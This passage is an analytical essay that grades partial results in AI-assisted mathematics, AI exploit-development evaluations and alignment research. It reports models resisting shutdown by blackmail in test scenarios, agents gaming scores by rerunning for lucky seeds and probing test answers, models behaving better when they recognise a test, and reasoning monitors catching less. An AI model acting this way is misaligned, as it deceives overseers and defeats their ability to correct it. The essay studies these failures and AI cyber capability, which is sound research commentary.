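The paper gives two reasons why going from 41.7% to 67.25% was not a large step towards 100%. Claude calculates that arguments of this type cannot get past about 68.2% without new information about how the zeros are spaced. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) also cites a preprint by Knausgård that came soon after, in October, and reached 67.35%, a tenth of a percentage point closer to this limit.

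The second reason is more fundamental. The facts about zeta that the proof uses are also true of certain similar functions, such as the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which have zeros off their critical lines. If those facts were enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, they would also prove a false statement about these functions. Any proof of the hypothesis therefore has to use a property of zeta that these functions lack. Mathematicians can often test a partial result this way, and the test is more informative than the percentage.

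Even a bound of 100% would not have been enough. As Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* (2026) explains, a vanishingly small share of the zeros could still lie elsewhere. Similarly, perfect squares make up a share of the whole numbers that shrinks towards 0%, even though there are infinitely many of them.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis, even for an optimist. Anthropic also wrote that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof.

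### The proof in November

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function.

Maynard and Anthropic still seem to have been right about the August techniques. The November proof is based on Stepanov's argument for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the corresponding hypothesis was proved decades ago. Alpöge and Claude looked for a version of that argument for ordinary numbers, and built it from long chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives a shorter arrangement of the proof that runs to more than 500 pages. The proof bounds a determinant from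 above and below, and bears little resemblance to the two-page core of the August argument.

The two projects shared people and tools. Alpöge had studied the August result, and both proofs use Weil's formula connecting zeros with primes. The first project may therefore have helped with the second, but there is little sign that the two-thirds bound itself was a step in the second proof. The most helpful weakened variant was one mathematicians had already solved completely, in a setting with a similar structure.

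Fermat's Last Theorem has a similar history. By 1993, computers had helped prove it for every exponent up to four million, which brought a general proof no closer. Ribet's conditional result from 1986 was a better sign because it showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Wiles then proved enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem, with Taylor's help on the final step. A partial result is therefore more promising if it connects the full problem to something people know how to attack than if it covers more cases.

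In August, a forecaster should have treated the two-thirds bound as weak evidence about how the Riemann hypothesis would be proved and strong evidence about AI. The limits of one method are little guide to how soon a capable researcher will find another. Few forecasters seem to have moved their estimates enough. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

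### Elliptic curves and the missing finishing line

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y^2 = x^3 + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large, so there is no known target against which to measure partial progress.

Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Anyone can verify each record exactly by checking that the listed solutions lie on the curve and are independent.

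A curve of rank at least 29 rules out every limit below 29, but is consistent with a higher limit or no limit. No list of individual records, however long, could show whether ranks are bounded. A statistical model by Park, Poonen, Voight and Wood predicts that only finitely many curves have rank above 21, so these two curves do not contradict it.

The step from 28 to 29 deserves credit as the result of a hard search and probably belongs at Level 2, but it makes no sense to grade it as 4% progress towards anything. Someone who wants to forecast an answer to the boundedness question should look for new methods of proof instead.

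### Formal statements and the intended theorem

The Riemann proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Nobody could read it all, but a reader only needs to trust the checking programs and make sure that the final theorems are the intended ones.

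In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes how he checked both the proof and the statements it proves. Working with Claude Code, he compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through a second, independently written checker. He also published the five statements and explained why they match what mathematicians mean by the two hypotheses.

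The explanation is necessary because a small mistake can make a statement trivial. The usual infinite sum for zeta converges only for inputs whose real part is greater than 1, where zeta has no zeros. A theorem restricted to those inputs would be true and easy to prove, but a careless reader could mistake it for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean theorem about false matches in the AES paper had a related problem.

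The Riemann hypothesis is one of the easier cases, since mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Problem 124 is harder, because even a careful reader cannot be sure which version Erdős had in mind. The length of the proof is a useful check for such problems. If a question has been open for decades and the formal proof is very short, someone should reread the question before announcing the answer.

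### Who gets the credit

Cryptographers mostly ask whether an attack works, and credit is secondary. In mathematics, credit affects the grade because a result that repeats earlier work has no novelty. Checking a proof in Lean does not help with this because, as Feng and colleagues point out, formal verification does not guarantee that a paper credits the right people.

They think only people should be authors, because an author has to answer for everything in a paper, including its attributions. People therefore wrote the final versions of all their papers, even the one whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. In August, Anthropic instead listed Claude as the sole author. A note on the first page describes what Sumner and the others did, and names Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman as responsible for communicating the result. Either arrangement can work as long as a named person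 answers for mistakes and the contributions are clear.

The August paper also handled earlier work well. Copies of Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result, and Maynard praised Anthropic's announcement for its restraint and for giving others due credit.

Disclosure was weaker in February, when OpenAI said it was "highly likely" that an internal model had solved six of the ten FirstProof problems. Experts soon found a flaw in one solution, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts accept the other five. But OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the model and did not disclose how, so outsiders cannot tell whether those five solutions belong in class A or class C. AI companies and mathematicians both have an incentive to exaggerate, because both attract more attention if they overstate how much an AI contributed.

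### What carries over from cryptography

Most of the description used for ciphers works for a mathematical result. Here it is for the August bound.

| Entry | Zeta-zero result |
|---|---|
| Full problem | Every zero, apart from the well-understood ones, lies on the critical line |
| Weakened variant | At least a fixed share of them do |
| Assumptions | None |
| Goal | Count zeros that are both simple and on the line |
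| Best earlier result | 5/12, from 2020 |
| Generic cost | No counterpart |

In mathematics, an entry for assumptions replaces the one for the attacker's powers. A careful grader would also record the exact wording of the question and its source, which would have exposed the easier reading of problem 124. Identifying the best earlier result requires a thorough literature search, since a problem marked open may have been solved in an overlooked remark.

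The last entry has no counterpart in mathematics because mathematicians have no equivalent of trying every key. Nobody can say how much work the Riemann hypothesis should take. The closest substitute is the amount of computing an AI system uses. Feng and colleagues suggest this as a rough measure of how difficult a problem is for the agent. They found that every FirstProof problem Aletheia answered took more computing than Erdős problem 1051, and the seventh problem took about ten times as much as anything they had seen before.

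But this measures the model as much as the problem. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the computing that Deep Think needed to reach a given score on olympiad problems fell about a hundredfold, though the problems were no easier. Mathematics also has no setting for difficulty like the number of rounds. Moving from 67% to 68% of the zeros might take a small adjustment or a new idea, and the percentages don't show which.

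A mathematical result can also keep its value after a stronger one replaces it. The November proof showed that all the zeros in question lie on the critical line, so the August bound no longer adds anything about their position. It has also been surpassed as a bound on simple zeros, because Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat showed in 2020 that at least 67.92% are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the November proof made their result unconditional.

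The August method may still be useful. In September, Lamzouri published a new proof of the two-thirds bound, which suggests that mathematicians care about how a bound is proved as well as the number. They have treated the Riemann proof the same way. Within a week of its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten its 17 million lines as about 76,000. The shorter version proves the same theorems but gives people a much better chance of understanding why they are true.

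## Applying the scale to software security

Researchers mostly test AI models on easier versions of the software attacks that people worry about. The full problem is to take control of a program that people use, in its usual setup, while its owners try to stop the attacker. An attack starts from a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to get around a program's security. The code or input that takes advantage of the flaw is called an exploit.

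### Easier settings in security tests

Modern systems have protections that make flaws harder to exploit. One places a program's parts at random locations in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. Another, called a sandbox, limits what else an attacker can reach after taking control of a program. Switching off these protections is the closest equivalent to removing rounds from a cipher.

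*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much standard protections reduce AI models' ability to exploit software flaws. The researchers gave models 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the core of the Linux operating system, and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With the protections off and two hours for each flaw, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The researchers then switched the protections on and repeated only the successful tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Both figures may be slightly low, because a model that first failed on a flaw through bad luck was not tested on it again.

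A known flaw is easier to exploit than an unknown one, because someone has already found it. But *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that known flaws are in some ways more dangerous. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, and many machines stay unpatched for some time. For those machines, exploiting a known flaw is the full problem, as breaking a 1,024-bit RSA key is for systems that still use one.

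Some tests count a crash as a success, although crashing a program takes much less skill than controlling it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 but reached level 5, full control of what the program does next, on only ten targets. The earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 got as far as level 3 once.

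### From bug to working exploit

Security researchers distinguish several grades of result. The examples are all from Carlini and colleagues.

| Grade | What the researcher has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The program misbehaves or crashes | A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that would be hard to exploit |
| Exploitable flaw | An attacker could use the bug to do harm | A flaw in cloud software that could crash the host machine, but which the model could not turn into a working exploit |
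| Working exploit | The attack succeeds in a test setting | 181 exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox |
| Exploit against a default installation | The attack succeeds with the usual protections on | Four flaws combined to escape both of a web browser's sandboxes |

The test that produced the 181 Firefox exploits had no sandbox, which is mentioned only in a footnote. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is still fair because that model was given the same test. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

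*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path from bug to exploit into 16 steps in five tiers. A model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, get outside that sandbox, and finally run code of its choice. Lee and Brumley tested models on 41 known flaws in ordinary release versions of V8 with every protection on, and gave them the patch for each flaw. Publicly available models could usually reach the code and often cause a crash, but rarely got much further. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 21, counting runs in which the model got extra prompts to keep going or finish in time.

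Cheng and colleagues compare the top step to taking over one browser tab, which is less than control of the whole computer. A default build of V8 is therefore the full problem for someone studying V8, but a weakened variant for someone worried about Chrome.

The attacker's goal also affects how serious a low grade is. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines over a network. Crashing a machine doesn't give the attacker control of it, but repeated crashes could bring down a company's network.

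### The CVSS severity score

The usual way to score a flaw's severity is FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm the attack could do. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the factors, which include whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something for the attack to work, and whether the attack could expose data, alter it or make a system unavailable.

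Two optional groups of metrics adjust this score. Threat metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether anyone has published or used an exploit. Environmental metrics cover where a particular organisation runs the software. If nobody fills these in, the system assumes the worst case. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) therefore says that a base score measures severity and warns against using it alone to judge risk. As Rapid7 (2023) explains, only the organisations that use the software can supply the missing information, so a lab announcing a flaw can't give a final score for everyone.

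MSSP Alert cites a report by the security company VulnCheck that found confirmed attacks on only 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. The true share is probably higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but a high base score for severity is still poor evidence that anyone will exploit a flaw.

CVSS scores also mean less than a cryptographer's exponents. The formula is based on expert opinion, as NIST (2022) notes in a study of version 3. A score of 8 does not mean twice the danger of a 4. A base score does not show how hard the flaw was to find or whether the model that found it could exploit it.

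### The AI Security Institute's test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

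AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The average hides how much the attempts varied. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failures averaged only about 18. As with cipher rounds, the share of steps completed is a poor measure of how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, because one hard step can block all the rest.

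Mythos Preview could not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished it in three of ten attempts and finished The Last Ones in six of ten. The failure in April was therefore a poor guide to what the newer version could do by May.

AISI says these networks were easier to attack because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

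Other experiments suggest that defenders can greatly limit an AI attacker. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two of the networks, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none against the best defensive set-up. On a simulated military network, it went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. The defenders helped less on a company network, where the attacker still gained control of 55% as many machines as it had with no defender. A smaller defending model spotted the attacker there sooner but then made serious mistakes, and the attacker did as well as it had with no defender. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops this smaller model, so they have an interest in showing that AI defenders work, though they also report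 its failure.

When AISI ran AI agents on a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged nothing they did. Adding such a product to The Last Ones would have made the network look better defended without making it much harder to attack.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that people often confuse. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

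The index includes both an easier setting, ExploitGym with protections off, and a harder one, ExploitBench with protections on. Epoch AI also adjusted the ExploitGym scores because the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can give an attacker control. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits are 17% of all 898 flaws but about 27% of the ones that are probably exploitable. The index is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show which real systems they could break into.

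The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might also have found many more flaws with that much computing. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Opus 4.6 was therefore already good at finding flaws, although it could hardly exploit any.

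The strongest evidence for scepticism comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data that developers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier models were already very good, but the result may also mean that curl had few flaws left to find.

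Anthropic's crash test is better evidence of some improvement, because every model had the same number of runs. Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6. The result is still inconclusive, since a run of the newer model may cost more. A fair test would give both models the same budget on the same code, which would need to contain plenty of undiscovered flaws. Epoch AI sees a clear jump in exploiting flaws and an uncertain gain in finding them, which seems right. It also thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which would save the people who check the model's reports a lot of time.

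### Grades on the cryptographers' scale

| Result | What made it easier | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test networks | No defenders, access already gained | Broken, for small undefended networks |
| ExploitGym, 157 flaws | Known flaws, protections off | Broken, for those set-ups |
| ExploitBench, 18 of 41 flaws | Known flaws, patch supplied, V8 tested without the rest of the browser | Broken, for those versions of V8 |
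| Epoch AI's seven-month jump | A mixture of settings | None, because it compares models and not targets |
| Serious flaws found in real software | Nothing removed from the target, but no exploit required | Roughly "wounded" until someone builds an exploit |

The grade "broken" appears so often because these attacks were carried out. Few software attacks are only theoretical, so the "attacked" grade rarely applies. Readers therefore learn less from the grade than from the description of the target.

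Software also has no generic attack to beat. One substitute is an expert's time, such as AISI's 20 hours. Another is the market price of an exploit. Lee and Brumley note that for each flaw in their benchmark, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit.

A program's grade can also improve. Once attackers can break a cipher, it stays broken, but developers can often fix a program within days. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws behind the 181 Firefox exploits in the next version. A grade for software should therefore include the version number and date.

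### Checking an attack by running it

Most software security results rank at the top of the scale because researchers can run the whole attack. In ExploitGym, a model has to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by breaking in. ExploitBench uses fresh random values in each check, so a model can't pass by printing an answer it saw earlier.

A model can succeed without using the flaw it was told to exploit. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw. Either flaw harms the victim, but the distinction matters to a developer who wants to know how dangerous the original flaw is. The model may also remember a published exploit. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to existing walkthroughs for a few Linux flaws, so they put more weight on previously unknown flaws.

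Outsiders often can't run the attack themselves. In April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic had found, so publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of its reports and exploits. When it releases a document, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it existed in April. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to tell whether the exploit works.

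### Why protections do not add up like rounds

Each extra round of a cipher usually makes every attack harder, but a software protection may stop one exploit completely and have no effect on another. Suppose each of two protections, used alone, stops 70 out of 100 exploits. If they stop the same 70, using both still lets 30 through, but if each stops the 30 that the other misses, using both stops all 100. The number of protections an attacker has overcome is therefore not a security margin.

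In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits with protections on, while GPT-5.5 kept only three of 27. In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 kept a larger share than Mythos Preview, eight of 22 compared with three of 12. The kernel numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that each protection cuts every model's success by a fixed factor.

Attackers can also combine flaws. In *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, Stephens describes finding three flaws in a web application that would have been rated medium, low and informational. Together they gave him credentials for the company's cloud systems, so he reported them as one critical finding. Epoch AI notes that two companies saw Mythos Preview combine low-severity flaws in the same way. A team that fixes only the flaws with the highest individual scores would miss these combinations.

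For this reason, some evaluators have started to score whole operations. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a draft scale for attacks that link many separate tasks, and mentions a recent case in which a swarm of AI agents kept up an intrusion for several days. A simpler precaution is to record what each attack needs at the start and what it gives the attacker at the end, then check whether one result supplies what another lacks. AISI's test, for example, begins with the attacker already inside the network, and an exploit for an internet-facing program can provide that access. A reader who graded the two separately might dismiss the test because it assumes access and the exploit because it captures only one machine, but an attacker could use the exploit to get in and then carry out the attack in the test.

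## Applying the scale to alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI models behave as people intend. The full problem is to find a method that keeps a highly capable model behaving well in real use, including in situations nobody thought to test. OpenAI describes the goal as good behaviour that carries over to many contexts and survives deliberate attempts to break it. OpenAI also warns that a model can seem aligned in a company's own tests without being reliably aligned in production.

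*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Nearly every alignment result therefore comes from a weakened version of the problem. An easier problem makes an alignment method look safer than it is, whereas removing rounds from a cipher makes the cipher look less safe than it is. As with any defence, passing an easy test is only weak evidence that the method is safe, while failing one is strong evidence that it isn't.

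### How researchers weaken the problem

The most common change is to use a smaller model, because a training run that would take weeks on a leading model may take an hour or two on a small one. Researchers also plant flaws in models so they know what a good method should find or remove. A flaw that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find or remove than a planted one.

Narrow tests also weaken the problem, because they use a few invented scenarios to represent everything a model might encounter in use. Some experiments replace the human supervisor with a weak AI model to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

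The easiest change to overlook is that the model gets no further training. Researchers often test a model right after applying their method, but a commercial model may then go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks and could undo the improvement.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

Three 2026 studies from Anthropic measured both a weakened variant and something nearer the full problem. The first was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do better than its teacher. The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

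PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the same student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

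The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Unlimited scoring makes a high score less trustworthy. Some agents trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the search.

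The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding tasks. The best idea worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

The test nearest to the full problem used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. But the researchers tested an idea from the agents that had scored 0.78, rather than the one that had scored 0.97. They also suspect they applied it badly, because they only let the model pick an answer without reasoning first. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would work at that scale.

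Even with a larger model, calculating PGR would still require correct labels, and people supervising a model that knows more than they do may not have any. They could use a method that scored 0.97 in the laboratory and be unable to tell whether it had worked.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their test averages results across three kinds of scenario, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

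| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

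The advice data is the least like the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model only has to give good advice. A low score after this training is therefore harder to attribute to the model having learned the test.

Separate audits support the same conclusion. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on audits that covered other situations. The model trained on advice did best overall among those compared. Kutasov and colleagues call the first approach risky because it lowers the test score, making a problem less likely to be noticed, without making the model much safer.

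Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Anthropic also changed other parts of its training between the two models, so the newer training may not account for the whole difference.

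Sonnet 4.5's good scores may also have another cause, because a model, unlike a cipher, can behave better when it recognises a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, recounts how the model seemed to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations because it had realised it was being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs acting well. Together these cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that later training was also meant to make the model less harmful. The experiment therefore does not show that the benefits would survive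 long training that rewards only finished code. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

A method's effect can also depend on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values, so repeating only the alignment training on another model could produce a different result.

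Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was summarizing experience, not reporting a measurement, but this is still a good reason not to assume that the success of the advice data is typical.

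### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study by AI agents, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents trained models with two to seven billion parameters. For each kind of behaviour, they tried to improve the scores on three to five public tests without seeing the questions.

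The researchers then made the problem harder by using a test the agents had not been told about, models up to 4.7 times larger, and Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour from another. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to the larger models and, with few exceptions, to Petri. When the agents optimised for only one public test, the result did not generalise.

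In an experiment closer to the full problem, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The model being trained was far larger than in the other experiments, but the test was less independent. Petri was a separate check in the small-model experiments, whereas here Sonnet 5 used Petri's scores to choose the training data, so 65% is a score on the measure it was optimising.

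The claim in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" also needs qualifying. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a model's score on a capability test clearly fell, and with their sample sizes a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten is hard to explain that way.

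The comparison with people depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those human proposals. The researchers also submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep the best of about 150 attempts.

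### Who checked the agents' work

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many for people to repeat. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began, so it could not change its explanation to fit the result. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the code against the rules, and later helped search the records of the agents' work for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases, mostly attempts to get a lucky score by rerunning the same method. None of the 39 involved a method the researchers reported as a success.

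This is a serious attempt at review, but the same model did the research and much of the checking. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with the same training may share blind spots, and that the errors left after review will be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing. They also warn against treating several studies as independent when they all rest on one assumption.

An invented example shows how much a shared mistake can weaken the evidence from several studies. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten studies look for signs of scheming and find none. Each study would never flag an honest model, but would miss a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, all ten would miss a scheming model about once in a thousand tries, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10%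 chance that the studies share a mistake that would make them all miss scheming, the chance that the model is scheming is about 9%, and more studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Outside review could expose such a mistake if the reviewers can run their own tests. Anthropic released the code for both studies by AI agents, so other groups can repeat them. Claims about a whole model are harder to check. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, worked only from the report and could not test the models behind its claims. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

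### When a failure is strong evidence

The blackmail tests were contrived, which makes the failure more informative. If a model misbehaves in a simple fictional scenario, that is enough to show a gap in its training, without a more realistic test. Kutasov and colleagues traced this gap mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice at using tools or acting alone.

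A method that fails on a small model may still work on a larger one. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but they think these ideas might work on more capable ones. A larger model may be better at hiding bad behaviour, but it may also be better at understanding what its trainers want. Failure on an easier test is strong evidence against a method if researchers keep the model the same, but if they also change the model, the failure may just show that the smaller model lacked some ability the method needs.

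### What cryptographers have that alignment researchers lack

Alignment researchers have no shared target comparable to recovering an AES key, which cryptographers define in the same way. OpenAI wants behaviour that holds up across contexts, Bowkis and colleagues want a reliable estimate of the probability that a model is not scheming, and Chen and colleagues measure ten specific failures. A method could do well on all ten and leave the probability of scheming unchanged.

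Alignment research also has no equivalent of the number of rounds, which researchers can raise to make the problem steadily harder. Increasing model size does not have this steady effect, and small details of a test can matter as much as size. In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Cryptographers can use trying every key as a fixed baseline, but the baseline for alignment scores is usually whatever the untrained model does. Two training methods can therefore look very different even if they produce models that are equally safe by the chosen measure. Suppose two models both reach a safety score of 80% after training. If one started at 50%, its method closed 60% of the gap to 100%. If the other started at 70%, its method closed only a third of the gap.

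The systems that alignment research studies also change. AES-128 is the same cipher it was in 2001, but each new AI model can invalidate an old safety result. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An unchanged monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may therefore catch less than it did a year ago. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations: models' tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

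Nobody knows when present methods will stop working. *Returning to ARC* argues that even optimists about monitoring and control expect these techniques to fail at some level of capability, and that different techniques may well fail together. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) judges most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. The two judgments are compatible because aligning current models is a weakened version of the full problem of aligning future ones.

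### Whether to use the scale anyway

The best argument for borrowing the cryptographers' practice is that people already grade alignment results, but they do it carelessly. A reader who hears that AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap will probably assume the method also works on a commercial model. Researchers could prevent this mistake with a short description of the variant they tested, which would take a few minutes to write and would also show which experiment to do next.

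The argument against using the scale is that grades suggest a common unit, which alignment results don't have. Cryptographers can compare 2^100 with 2^126, but a PGR of 0.97 and a safety score of 65% measure unrelated things. A published scale could also become a target. For example, training on cases like the blackmail test would have improved a model's grade while leaving its behaviour elsewhere much the same. A filled-in table can also seem complete when it omits failures that nobody has thought of.

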